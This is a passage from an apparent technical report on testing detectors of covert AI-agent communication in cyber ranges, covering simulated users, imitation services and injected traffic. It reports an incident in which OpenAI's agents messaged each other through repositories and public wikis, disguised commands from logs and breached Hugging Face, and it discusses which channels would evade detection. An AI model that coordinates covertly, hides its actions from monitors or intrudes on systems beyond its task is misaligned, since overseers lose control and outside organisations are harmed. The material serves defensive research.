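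OpenAI makes a stronger claim for a different kind of detector, which reads an agent's written reasoning and actions rather than network traffic. The company writes that the monitor it now runs would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed the message board openly in their reasoning. But it is a judgement made in hindsight, and OpenAI does not say how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged in the same weeks.

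The records such a monitor would read may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each refers to. Only the organisation that runs an agent can normally read its reasoning, so an office with someone else's agents on its network would have to rely on traffic records and evidence from its own machines.

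Even those records need protection. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents that entered OpenAI's internal systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

### The same agents on a busy network

Hugging Face detected the intruders faster than OpenAI did, although its network was a working platform full of legitimate activity. The agents first ran commands on its servers on 11 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Detection therefore took at most five days, compared with 11 days for OpenAI after messaging resumed.

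Hugging Face used language models to sort security records and separate real signals from daily noise. A correlation among several signals then revealed the break-in. An invented example shows why this can work on a busy network. Suppose that three kinds of warning each appear in 1% of harmless windows. If they occur independently, all three coincide in

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001$$

of harmless windows, or one in a million. A defender could accept three rather weak warnings together where each alone would produce far too many false alarms.

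The calculation assumes that false alarms from the three warnings are independent, but harmless events tend to cluster. If a routine software update sets off all three warnings together in one of every 2,000 windows, the combined false-positive rate is about 500 times higher than calculated. A range without such updates would never show this coincidence, so it could exaggerate the benefit of combining warnings even more than the benefit of a single warning. Hugging Face does not report which signals it combined or how often the combination had previously produced false alarms.

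The intruders' command channel ran over public services, including Hugging Face's own. According to OpenAI, a program on the compromised servers checked for new instructions every five seconds. That is 17,280 requests a day from each machine, more than ten times the average number of web records per device in the company network that Hu and colleagues studied. Such frequent requests would look very strange on an office computer. They may have been less conspicuous on these servers, which processed datasets, because the instructions were stored in a dataset. Neither company says the timing of the requests led to the discovery of the intrusion.

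Hugging Face detected the agents stealing credentials and moving between groups of servers, which security teams already look for. It could not see the agents' 70,000 messages, which were on OpenAI's side. Its success therefore shows that defenders can find a conspicuous intrusion amid real traffic, but gives little evidence about whether they can find covert messages.

After the detection, language models reconstructed the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events, a job that Hugging Face says would usually take days. These models started from a log of the attacker's actions, so their task was easier than the one Chona and colleagues set, which was to find an attack among ordinary records.

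The July detection may not have been the first opportunity to detect the agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from 13 May. Outside experts agreed with the attribution but saw no sign that this earlier attempt led to a breach. Hugging Face did not comment, so it is unclear whether the company noticed the attempt in May.

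### Detection rates that nobody has measured

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviewed the research on such agents in July, shortly after the first disclosures. Of the five kinds of risk it covered, command channels that agents run by themselves had the least published research. Researchers had not established which detector could achieve meaningful recall against a swarm that keeps moving its command channel, or how many false positives would result. Siddik also warned against treating the thousands of recorded actions as a detection rate, since they measure only how much the agents did.

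The reports published in August supplied larger numbers but did not fill this gap. METR's figure of 70,000 is a count of all messages, not of those a detector flagged, and there is no matching record of harmless activity or false alarms. If OpenAI kept the repository's full request logs, researchers could run a detector over them and compare its alerts with METR's list of messages. They would have to allow for missing entries, since agents also used smaller boards. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. Even then, the results would apply to a service used almost entirely by AI agents.

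Siddik's review also reports that Anthropic, another AI company, looked back over 141,006 test runs in which models might have had internet access and found three incidents, spread over six runs. These were unauthorised intrusions, not hidden messages, so the figure is only a rough guide to how rare covert channels are. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per run would have flagged about 141 harmless runs and at most the six runs with incidents, giving a precision of about 4% at best.

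The OpenAI incident also differs from agent replication in ways that affect detection. An evaluation launched every agent with a working model already behind it. None had to install a copy of itself on another machine, as the agents did in the experiments of Air and colleagues, so there was no transfer of tens of gigabytes for a sensor to detect. A replicating group would usually start small, rather than with tens of thousands of agents on one service, and would probably send far fewer messages.

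The test encouraged agents to communicate. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The model most involved was an internal one that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Some agents had also earned rewards in training after using improvised channels. A group with solvable tasks and different training might send very few messages, so the number of messages and the share of agents that took part are not sensible defaults for a range.

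### A silent wiki and some busier sites

During the same months, another group of OpenAI's agents used public websites to exchange answers to timed research questions. One was DSE Wiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. It comes close to a natural experiment in thin background traffic because it had recorded only about ten edits in 20 years, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. At that rate, nine days would average about 0.01 edits.

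The agents began posting there on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed something was wrong nine days later, on 2 June, without needing a detector. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the peak to the week after 16 June, when agents made about 13,000 edits.

But the moderator took the posts for spam and began deleting them. Independent researchers did not publicly identify them as messages between AI agents until 4 September, three months after the moderator found them. The researchers had been looking for traces of agents on the internet, and attribution was fairly easy because around half of the accounts had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI. Thin background traffic made the posts easy for a volunteer to notice, but not to identify. A range experiment that credits a detector with finding a covert channel should therefore check whether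 an analyst who received the alert would have recognised the channel.

The traces on other sites were much smaller. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built, and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. Volunteers found some of these by searching for odd names and phrases that the agents had reused elsewhere. By 10 September they had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, although *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) notes that most finds were a handful of posts and that many lacked independent confirmation.

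All these searches relied on text that anyone could read. If agents had left the same notes in a private chat group or a shared folder, nobody outside the platform could have found them this way. A company's network sensor, which cannot read encrypted messages, would hardly have registered 30 edits over two or three months.

The full extent of unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents is still uncertain. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about such activity and was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Many of these cases may involve unauthorised access without communication between agents, so they cannot be used as a count of covert channels.

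### Human intruders on the same kinds of service

Intruders used legitimate services for command channels long before AI agents did. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Yao et al., 2023) analysed 10,000 malware samples and found that 893, or about 9%, used web applications such as file-sharing and chat services. These samples came from 97 malware families and abused 29 applications. Their number had risen by 226% since 2020, and fewer of them than before relied on attacker-controlled servers.

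That 9% is a share of known malware, and it includes programs that used a web application only to store files or deliver further code. The precision formula requires the share of an office's traffic windows that contain a hidden command channel, and the 9% measures neither that nor the share of infected machines with such a channel. It still shows that a range without such applications leaves out a method that real intruders use regularly. It probably understates how often they use it, because researchers can analyse only the malware that somebody has caught.

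Microsoft reported in November 2025 that its incident responders had found a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access) while investigating a network that July. The backdoor, SesameOp, received its instructions through an OpenAI programming interface. The intruders had been in the network for several months, though the backdoor may have been newer. The responders found it by examining suspicious files on the compromised machines. In an office whose staff use AI models every day, an analyst would have learned almost nothing from the destination of the backdoor's connections.

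| Where the channel ran | Known period | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package repository | 12 May to 5 July and 8 to 20 July 2026 | Staff saw messages in late May; later alerts came from side effects |
| DSE Wiki | 24 May to 22 June 2026, and briefly in early July | A moderator saw spam; researchers identified agents in September |
| Chemistry class wiki | May to July 2026 | Outside researchers searched for traces of agents |
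| Public services, including Hugging Face's own | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face correlated several security signals |
| OpenAI programming interface (SesameOp) | Unknown; intruders present for several months by July 2025 | Responders examined compromised machines |

The periods range from a few days to several months, but five cases are too few to establish a typical duration. The selection is also biased, because each case came to light when people noticed something else the agents or intruders did, or found readable text or files they had left behind. A channel that ran for a year through a busy platform without such signs would be missing from the table.

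## Generating background traffic with simulated users and imitation services

Few organisations can spare staff to work on a closed network for weeks, so range teams install user simulators, like the programs that simulated the office staff on Crate. The simulated users need outside services to contact, and a closed network cannot reach the real ones, so the team has to imitate them.

### From a timetable to packets

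Most user simulators go through four steps.

1. The range team gives each simulated user a profile with a job, accounts and applications.
2. The simulator chooses the next action from a timetable, by chance or with a trained model.
3. Software carries out the action in a real browser, mail program or word processor on a range machine.
4. The application produces network traffic, just as it would for a person.

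When a simulated user opens a web page, the browser looks up the site's address and fetches the text, pictures and scripts, so nobody has to model that traffic. LARIAT, the Lincoln Laboratory simulator that Braje describes, normally controls applications through their programming interfaces, which also report whether an action succeeded. For applications without a suitable interface, a companion tool called K0ALA finds buttons and text boxes in the screen image and sends mouse movements and keystrokes.

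Generating packets directly takes fewer resources. Commercial packet generators replay recorded packets or produce streams that imitate particular protocols, and Lincoln Laboratory used one to add volume and variety to its background traffic. But such traffic has no user or application behind it, so an intruder cannot take over the apparent sender, and a detector that relies on evidence from the machine itself, like the one Canale and Soulis built, has nothing to examine.

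GHOSTS, an open-source simulator from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI), now offers two ways to generate traffic. According to CMU SEI's *GHOSTS NPC Framework*, the full Windows version operates browsers and office programs, while a light version generates traffic without opening applications and suits ranges that need hundreds of simulated users on one host. The light version needs less hardware, but its users' traffic all comes from one small program, so it may look more uniform than traffic from people with different browsers.

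Simulators also add traffic. *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 100 simulated users performed 1.65 million actions during a military training exercise, while their machines polled the central GHOSTS server 3.7 million times for instructions or to deliver results. If a sensor recorded this polling, every machine with a simulated user would appear to have a command channel, and a detector could pick out the agents' machines because they did not poll the server. *D2U* (Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends a separate connection for control messages. K0ALA and the simulator described in *Realistic simulation of users for IT systems in cyber ranges* (Dey and Totel, 2021) avoid the problem by operating machines from outside. For *PicoDomain* (2020), a small dataset from a closed network, researchers logged users in and out by hand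 to leave fewer traces of automation in the logs.

### Scripted timetables

LARIAT's designers combine small tasks into larger ones. A simulated analyst might search the web for facts on a subject and then type them into a report. If the mail server fails, the user can switch to webmail. Braje wanted the models to work for tens or even hundreds of thousands of users, but gives no measurement of how closely their traffic resembles that of real people. In 2016, LARIAT's users could not yet react to pop-up messages, and the laboratory had only begun to model tasks that several users complete together.

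Even well-designed background traffic can fail during a test. On one day of an exercise at Lincoln Laboratory, image uploads to a social network fell sharply after about an hour. Later, successful page visits collapsed, perhaps because a web server was overloaded or someone had misconfigured a router. A team that did not monitor its simulated users might have tested a detector against much less traffic than it intended.

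In GHOSTS, a timetable lists each machine's tasks, and the team can set most of them to run in a fixed order, at random or in a loop. Updyke and colleagues recorded 34,579 hours of simulated activity, or about 346 hours per user, with an average of 48 actions an hour. If these figures cover a single two-week exercise, the software ran day and night, much longer than most office workers work, although some of those hours may have been scheduled idle time.

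That work's only evidence about realism is a survey of participants in three exercises. Only 22 of the 62 replied, and they gave high marks. But they were judging whether the exercise was convincing as training, which it can be even if its packet sizes, destinations and quiet periods differ greatly from those of an office.

Repetition is the best-known weakness of timetables. Defer (2023), in *Generating realistic background traffic*, warns that trainees soon recognise traffic that hardly varies, ignore it and see the attack at once. A detector trained on the same range can also learn to ignore this traffic and pick out the attack. Defer therefore derived GHOSTS timetables from recordings of real browsing. *ACTING* (2026) describes a platform that links several ranges and lets trainers change the simulated users' timetables during an exercise. These changes add variety but make the background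 harder to reproduce when a team wants to compare two detectors.

Random timing alone does not make users different from each other, so some teams assign roles. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes a GHOSTS range with five roles: an ordinary office user, an office user who will fall victim to the attack, an engineer, an ordinary operator of industrial equipment, and an operator who will fall victim. The separate victim roles could introduce simulation artefacts. If victims follow a different routine from their colleagues even before the attack, a detector may learn that routine and appear to have found the intruder.

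*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) takes an approach better suited to measuring false alarms. Its simulator picks harmless activities at random for each type of machine, without trying to reproduce how people work. The researchers chose activities that produce the same kinds of events as the attack, such as new processes, file changes and outgoing connections. These activities test a detector harder than many more visits to a news site would. However, the false-positive rate depends on how often the team schedules them, so it cannot be applied to an office unless we know how common such activities are there.

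### Learning one person's habits

D2U, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, replaces the hand-written timetable with a model of recorded behaviour. Oesch and colleagues used a script to log every half second which application was in the foreground. They collected 42 days of these records from one member of their team, reduced them to five-second steps and trained several models to generate new days in the same style.

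The first designs switched between applications far too often. In a simple model, the user stays in the current application at each step with probability $p$, so the probability of staying for $k$ steps in a row is $p^k$. With five-second steps and $p = 0.95$, a visit lasts 100 seconds on average, but only about 0.2% of visits reach ten minutes (120 steps). The real user often glanced at a program for a few seconds and sometimes worked in one for a long time, and no single value of $p$ reproduces both habits. The researchers solved this by selecting the next application first and then drawing a duration from those recorded for that application.

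In models that didn't account for the time of day, simulated users worked unusually early or late and logged out for long periods around midday. To correct this, the researchers sorted the hours of the recorded days into seven types and trained a separate model for each type. This worked well for two of the three kinds of model they tried, but in the third, simulated users still logged out too often at midday. The researchers judged the results by eye, comparing coloured charts of real and generated days.

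Preparing the data also removed some of the behaviour most likely to cause false alarms. The researchers discarded days with too little activity and filled gaps by copying nearby periods. They merged all seldom-used applications, including any that made up less than 1% of the record, into one category called "rare". These steps are sensible for training a model on 42 days of data, but an odd program that someone opens twice a year is the kind of activity a detector might mistake for an intruder.

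Oak Ridge's range had more than 300 active simulated users, but the user models that Oesch and colleagues describe came from only two people, both of whom co-wrote the paper. The simulated users visited sites from a list of the 100 most popular in the United States. Within an application, they always followed steps in a sensible order, such as starting the browser before opening a page. Real people mistype passwords, open the wrong file and click twice when a page is slow. DASH, a University of Southern California simulator that Oesch and colleagues mention, does allow for mistakes, with users who may misunderstand security and make less rational decisions under stress.

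### Ready-made personas and language models

A persona is a ready-made simulated user that a team can install without collecting any data. A widely used one comes with MITRE's Caldera, a tool for automating attacks in tests, and browses the web, watches online videos and runs simple commands at random intervals within preset limits. *PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025) installed this persona on 14 virtual machines in a university network, where a classifier trained on real devices rated its default behaviour as mostly non-human. Installing more copies with the default settings adds traffic but no new kinds of behaviour.

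Language models can make simulated users more varied and responsive. In *Chimera* (2025), each simulated employee is a language-model agent that plans its day and revises the rest of the plan after talking to colleagues. A conversation at ten o'clock can therefore lead to a shared document at eleven, which links two people's traffic in a way that separate timetables would not. Some employees are malicious and carry out attacks during their ordinary working day. The simulator labels those actions automatically because it scheduled them.

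The evidence is mixed on how closely simulated users resemble real ones. In *Simulating Web User Behavior Using LLM-Driven Browser Automation* (2025), a language model played an alarm system operator using camera-monitoring software in a browser. Security experts compared its behaviour with a person's and found it convincingly human. But *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 language-model simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between them and real users. The simulators missed some common patterns of behaviour and produced others that real users don't show.

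Both findings can be true. An expert watching one session can judge whether a person might have behaved that way, but cannot see that the next thousand sessions are nearly the same. A detector's false alarms depend on the whole range of behaviour, so the comparison across many users is more relevant to detection, even though it did not involve network traffic.

Simulating users with language models creates two further problems in a range for AI agents. First, each decision a simulated user makes requires a call to a model. If those calls cross the monitored network, the simulator may produce the most regular platform traffic on the range. The calls should travel over the separate control network, unless the simulated person would have used an AI model for that task. Second, simulated users may behave much like the agents under test, particularly if both run on the same model. A detector could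 then raise more false alarms than it would among people, and the range would understate the detector's performance.

Some simulators produce records without running any applications. *LEGION* (2026) generates logs for an invented company whose employees each have familiar devices and a preferred way of logging in. It deliberately includes harmless events that look like attacks. These logs can test a human or AI analyst, but they contain no packets for a network detector to examine. *Toward World Models for Network Defense* trains language models to produce both user actions and security logs. The training data came from an emulated network, so the models could not learn user habits that the emulation left out.

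| Simulator | How it chooses the next action | Use described | Check of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARIAT | Models built from small tasks | Exercises and tests, designed for thousands of users | None reported |
| GHOSTS (2018) | Timetable | About 100 users | 22 survey replies |
| D2U | Model of recorded application use | More than 300 users | Charts compared by eye |
| Caldera persona | Random choice among preset tasks | 14 machines | Classifier rated it mostly non-human |
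| Language model with a browser | Language model | One role | Judgement of security experts |

None of these checks compared a detector's false alarms on simulated users with its false alarms on real users, which is the comparison a range team most needs.

### Traffic that nobody starts

Even perfect simulated users would produce only part of an office's traffic. Lamp and colleagues sorted the fixed addresses in one university network by device type. In autumn 2024, 103 belonged to people's computers and 250 to printers, servers, thermostats and other machines that mostly work by themselves. Two periods of the night, from about midnight to 1:25 and from 2:49 to 5:39, helped their classifier separate the two groups. They attribute this to scheduled jobs such as software updates. In a range whose simulated users all stop work at five, an agent's message at three in the morning may be the only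 traffic on the network.

The simplest way to produce automated traffic is to run the software that causes it. Once the team installs file-synchronisation programs, backup jobs and servers that build and test code every night, they will run on their own schedules. Operating systems and server software add their own activity, which accounted for about half of the false alerts on Crate. But software designed to use the internet can behave strangely without it.

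*Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes a range with five simulated users who browsed web pages and used a file server. In one of four recordings, the browsers tried to send telemetry to an outside service, but the range's name server could not find the service's address. These failed look-ups accounted for about 216,000 of the recording's 238,000 traffic flows. On a working network, the look-up would have succeeded and the machine would have stored the answer for a while.

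The flood made a classifier that the team had trained on an earlier recording perform much worse. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A classifier trained on the flooded recording scored 0.74 on traffic of the same kind, so the task was still feasible, but the first classifier had learned from a different mix of traffic. Real software can therefore produce unrealistic traffic if one small service is missing. The same fault could also make a detector look better than it is. If every machine repeats the same failed look-up thousands of times, the failures add a huge number of benign windows or connections that are easy to classify, which lowers the false-positive rate.

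Package downloads are especially important to simulate because they resemble what agents do, as the behavioural twins in Canale and Soulis's test showed. Simulated developers should therefore install packages and rebuild software, sometimes with new dependencies, instead of only opening a code editor.

Calls to AI models also vary more than a single imitation service would reflect. An office program may contact a model's maker directly, or go through a cloud company, a reseller that offers models from many makers, or a relay run by the user's employer. Some programs use a model on the same machine and send nothing outside. Users can often change the route with a single setting. Canale and Soulis's catalogue has 184 entries for addresses where programs reach language models, and they cite a survey of nearly 10,000 developers' machines in which 43% ran at least two AI coding tools. In a range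 where everyone calls one model at one address, any other destination would look suspicious.

### Building a small internet

A browser on a closed range needs to find a server, trust it and get a sensible response. Lincoln Laboratory runs its own copy of the internet's domain name system, starting from the root servers, so requests for outside sites go to machines inside the range. For encrypted connections, those machines must also present certificates for the sites' names. The range team can create its own certificate authority, which vouches for these certificates, and set the range's machines to trust it.

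*PicoDomain* used a simpler internet of six websites, on subjects such as books, steak and holidays, with certificates that no authority had signed. Browsers normally warn about such certificates, and a sensor that records certificates would capture a feature that few popular sites share. Signing them with a private authority removes the warning but leaves the same unfamiliar issuer name on every certificate. A detector under test should therefore not be allowed to use the issuer field.

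For content, Lincoln Laboratory copied a few pages from each of tens of thousands of websites and copied other sites in depth so that simulated users could follow links. The copies do not change, so the team has to collect new ones from time to time. It does this outside the range, which never contacts the original sites.

Imitations of cloud storage, chat and code repositories must keep accounts, permissions, messages and earlier versions of files, not just stored pages, because what one user receives depends on what others have done. Suppose 12 colleagues share a folder and one of them saves a two-megabyte document. A working synchronisation service produces one upload and 11 downloads, or 24 megabytes in total. A service that accepts the file but discards it produces only the upload. The team should also fill the accounts with files and messages before the test starts.

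An imitation AI service can return prepared text of a plausible length at about the speed of a real model, which is enough for a simulated user who asks one question and reads the answer. But a coding agent acts on each answer before sending the next request, so it will soon stop or repeat itself if the answers make no sense. A small open model running inside the range would keep such an agent working.

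The choice of domain names also affects safety. *PicoDomain* used an invented ending, .inet, so a request that escaped the range would not have led to a real website. Software with built-in addresses needs the real names, so its requests could reach the real services if the isolation failed. The range's outer firewall should therefore block all outgoing traffic, whatever name a program requests.

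Lanfer, Brockmann and Aschenbruck (2025), in *Technical Report*, connected their test network to the internet instead of imitating it. Five client machines ran scripted bots that used an internal practice shop, file servers and mail, while a program followed links from a list of websites. This gave them genuine web traffic, but one of their attacks also chose its target from five machines on the public internet. That risk is unacceptable in a range with replicating agents. Their practice of having each client alternate between attacking and behaving normally is still worth copying, because it means a detector cannot succeed by learning which machines are hostile.

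Imitation services differ from real ones in some ways even when every page loads correctly. An imitation server in the next rack answers in well under a millisecond, while a distant real server may take a hundred. Hürten and colleagues used software that adjusts traffic to imitate realistic network conditions. Real sites also add advertisements, change suppliers and move to new addresses, whereas copied pages keep requesting the same items.

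Several imitation services on a range should share addresses, because many real services sit behind content-delivery networks, which use the same machines for unrelated customers. Canale and Soulis's detector could identify an AI provider behind such a network for only one to five minutes, while the computer still had the name lookup cached. If every imitation service has its own address, the same detector can identify the provider at any time and will seem better than it is.

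### Fifty machines for two thousand people

Suppose a range has 50 machines, each with one simulated user, and represents an office of 2,000 people. The office has 40 departments of 50 people, and the range imitates one of them. Each person makes 3,000 connections a day. The example's figures are illustrative, but the connection rate is close to the average of about 3,200 per labelled address in the autumn data of Lamp and colleagues.

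Each person uses 200 destinations: 150 that everyone in the office uses, 45 that only the department uses and five that nobody else uses. The office therefore has

$$150 + 40 \times 45 + 2{,}000 \times 5 = 11{,}950$$

destinations, and the range has $150 + 45 + 50 \times 5 = 445$.

| Quantity | Office | Range | Range multiplied by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections a day | 6,000,000 | 150,000 | 6,000,000 |
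| Machine-hours a day | 48,000 | 1,200 | 48,000 |
| Distinct destinations | 11,950 | 445 | 17,800 |
| Different people's habits | 2,000 | 50 | 50, each counted 40 times |

Multiplying the range's counts by 40 gives the right number of connections and machine-hours but too many destinations, because it counts the shared ones 40 times. The estimate is worse if the 50 users come from all 40 departments, because the range then has 2,200 destinations and multiplying by 40 gives 88,000. Even a correct total would not show which destinations are normal or who uses them.

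The team could instead make each machine 40 times as busy. The range would then carry six million connections a day, which may be adequate for testing a detector that counts traffic on the office's main link. But each machine would make 120,000 connections a day, which no office worker's computer does, so a detector that learns what is normal for each machine would learn an unrealistic baseline.

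Habits are the hardest to scale. Suppose four of the 2,000 people run a script that uploads files to a code repository every night, and a detector mistakes each upload for a covert message. The office gets four false alarms a day from this habit alone. If the team models its 50 users on people chosen at random, the chance that it misses all four is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{50}{2{,}000}\right)^4 \approx 90\%.$$

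Running the range for 40 days produces as many machine-hours as the office does in one day, but the chance of missing the habit is still 90%. The team would have to model about 1,050 people to have a 95% chance of including it.

A better method is to include unusual habits on purpose and correct for their frequency afterwards. If $n_h$ people in the office have habit $h$, and the range shows $f_h$ false alarms per person per day for that habit, the expected number of false alarms a day in the office is

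$$F = \sum_h n_h f_h.$$

| Group | People in the office | False alarms per person per day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | 1,900 | 0.001 | 1.9 |
| Developers | 96 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| People with the nightly script | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 10.7 |

A range with 50 ordinary staff would average 0.05 false alarms a day, and multiplying by 40 would predict two a day for the office. A range with 20 ordinary staff, 20 developers and ten people with the script would average about 11, which multiplies to 441. Applying the weights to the second range gives the correct figure for the office, about 11 a day, although the range's ordinary staff would be expected to cause only one false alarm in 50 days.

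The team must get the numbers of people from another source, such as the office's software inventory or a sample of its traffic records. The sum also includes only the habits somebody has listed. If nobody on the team knows about the nightly script, the estimate falls to 6.7 false alarms a day, and the team can't tell from the range that it is too low.

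## Generating background traffic from recordings, injected attacks and learned models

A recording of a real office's network includes traffic from the nightly script even if no one on the range team knows the script exists. The team can replay the recording on the range, insert the agents' traffic into it, or train a model on it to generate new traffic.

### Playing a recording back

Replay software reads stored packets from a file and sends them over the range's network at their original intervals. The recorded machines do not exist on the range, so the team first has to replace each recorded address with the same new address throughout and recalculate the checksums. Addresses also appear inside the answers to name lookups. If the team changes only the packet headers, the replayed machines will seem to contact servers whose addresses no lookup returned.

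The team also has to shift the timestamps, so that a recorded Monday morning falls on a Monday morning in the test, and replace machine and account names that are not in the range's directory. Replacing a name with one of a different length changes the packet size, which many detectors measure.

Even after this rewriting, recorded packets cannot be used to respond to a live agent. In an ordinary connection, each end numbers its data from a random starting point, and the other end confirms those numbers in its replies. A recorded reply confirms the numbers of the original connection, so a live machine discards it. Encrypted traffic has a further problem. The two ends agree on new keys for every session, so an agent cannot read a reply recorded from an earlier one. A sensor can therefore monitor replayed traffic, but agents cannot use a replayed code repository.

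Replayed office traffic does not react to the agents either. When OpenAI's agents overloaded the package repository, other programs that needed it presumably failed and tried again, whereas replayed traffic would have continued unchanged. Replaying one recorded day 30 times also increases the amount of traffic without making it more varied.

Suitable recordings are hard to obtain. Moore and colleagues note that even anonymised traffic can identify machines and reveal behaviour through its timing and through who communicates with whom. The steps owners take to protect people can also make a recording useless for some tests. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2020) describes the MAWI archive, which publishes 15 minutes of traffic from a link between Japan and the United States almost every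 day. The archive removes message contents and scrambles addresses inconsistently between files, so a detector cannot follow one machine from one day to the next and a per-machine baseline cannot be tested. Another dataset in the paper's survey, from an American research network, kept only one packet in 100. At that rate, a ten-packet message leaves no trace about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$).

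In *ConCap*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) recorded about 20 gigabytes of traffic on a home network with some 50 devices. They had the residents' permission, but for privacy they published only flow records with anonymised addresses and withheld the packets.

Recordings also go out of date. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that a fixed dataset represents real networks less well each year, although researchers need fixed datasets to compare detectors fairly. An office recording from 2021 contains no traffic from coding agents, so the frequent calls these agents make to AI models would stand out against it.

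### Inserting agent traffic into a recording

A team can avoid the problem of unresponsive machines by merging the agents' traffic into a recording of a real network. The agents run on an isolated range with services that answer them, a sensor captures their packets, and software adds the packets to the recording. The detector then reads the merged file. Mahoney and Chan's mixing experiment relied on the same principle.

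Garcia Cordero and colleagues built a tool for this called ID2T, which works in four steps.

1. It reads the recording and collects statistics, such as each machine's packet rate, the gaps between packets in each conversation and the spread of header values.
2. A script creates attack packets, or adapts packets captured from a real attack, so that their addresses, header values and intervals fit those statistics.
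3. The tool merges these packets with the recording.
4. It writes a label file with the attack's name, its number of packets, its start and end times, and its settings.

ID2T came with 12 scripted attacks. The one closest to communication between agents simulates a botnet, a group of compromised machines under common control. The user lists which machines send each other messages and when, and the script produces the packets.

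The label file gives start and end times but does not mark individual packets. That may be enough for a flood of traffic, but an agent's messages come from the same machine and in the same hour as harmless connections. Labelling everything from that machine as hostile would be the mistake that Goldschmidt and Chudá criticise. ID2T can mark each inserted packet, for example with a known hardware address, but its developers intend this mostly for debugging because the mark may become an artefact. A separate list of the inserted connections, hidden from the detector, is safer.

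The recording may also contain real attacks that nobody has labelled. Removing suspicious traffic reduces this risk, but it can make injected attacks too easy to detect. In one demonstration, Garcia Cordero and colleagues took four days of MAWI recordings and removed the flows that other detectors had marked as anomalous. They trained a detector on three of the days, and it found all the floods and port scans they inserted into the fourth.

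Even after this cleaning, two of the 270 ten-second training windows scored unusually high, and the researchers excluded them when setting the alert threshold. If such windows are harmless and occur at the same rate all day, they would cause about 64 false alarms a day. The demonstration shows that ID2T can produce repeatable tests, but a team that prepared its background traffic this way would remove much of the harmless but unusual traffic it needs to measure false alarms.

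### How inserted traffic gives itself away

Inserted packets can differ from the surrounding traffic in ways unrelated to the attack. Their header values may occur nowhere else in the recording, their intervals may be too regular, or they may lack the packet losses and retransmissions of a real network. Whether a value is an artefact depends on the recording. Garcia Cordero and colleagues give the example of attack packets that all have a time to live of 126, which is a defect only if the background packets do not. To avoid such mismatches, some of ID2T's scripts draw these values from the background traffic's distribution. ID2T does not handle IPv6, so it cannot insert agents' IPv6 connections.

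Timing is harder to correct after the capture. Suppose an agent's exchange with a repository takes 20 round trips. The exchange lasts 10 milliseconds on a range where each round trip takes half a millisecond, but two seconds over a real connection where each takes 100 milliseconds. Delaying every packet by the same amount would make the exchange start later but not last longer. The team has to stretch every round trip, or add a realistic delay while the agents are running.

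ConCap, a tool by Verkerken and colleagues, lets a team impose the delay during capture. It runs an attacker and its targets in isolated containers, and the team chooses the bandwidth, delay and packet loss. Nothing else runs there, so the tool can label every captured flow as part of the attack. The harmless traffic comes from a recording of another network.

Verkerken and colleagues compared ConCap with two physical machines on ten activities, including name lookups, a file download, port scans and password guessing. The number of flows matched in all ten, but the number of packets matched in only three. The file download took 4,910 packets on the physical machines and 1,675 in ConCap. In 21 variants of port scanning and password guessing, the number of flows again matched, and the packets' contents were the same apart from expected differences in the headers. Password guessing took 8%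 to 18% fewer packets in ConCap.

The researchers attribute these differences to normal variation between networks, which is plausible for the messages that confirm receipt of data. But one difference could easily expose inserted traffic. A web page of 10,918 bytes needed eight packets on the physical network and only two in ConCap, so ConCap's packets averaged almost 5,500 bytes. On an office network with the usual limit of 1,500 bytes per packet, a detector could pick them out by size alone.

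Verkerken and colleagues also tested whether detectors could tell the difference. They trained five classifiers to recognise password guessing, using either ConCap's version of the attack or one from either of two public datasets, and tested them on the other version. Classifiers trained on ConCap's version found 98% to 100% of the public datasets' attack flows. This is good evidence that they had learned to recognise the attack, because a classifier that had only learned to recognise ConCap would have missed attacks recorded elsewhere. Classifiers trained on the public datasets found 86% to 100% of ConCap's flows, so a team that tests an existing detector with inserted ConCap traffic could understate the detector's detection rate by up to 14 percentage points. Results on the home network were similar, and false-positive rates stayed below 0.1% throughout.

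All these classifier tests used password guessing, which makes hundreds of similar connections. A few short messages between agents might not transfer as well. A simple precaution is to capture harmless activity on the same range and insert that too. If the detector also flags the harmless traffic, it is probably recognising the range.

### Models that learn to produce traffic

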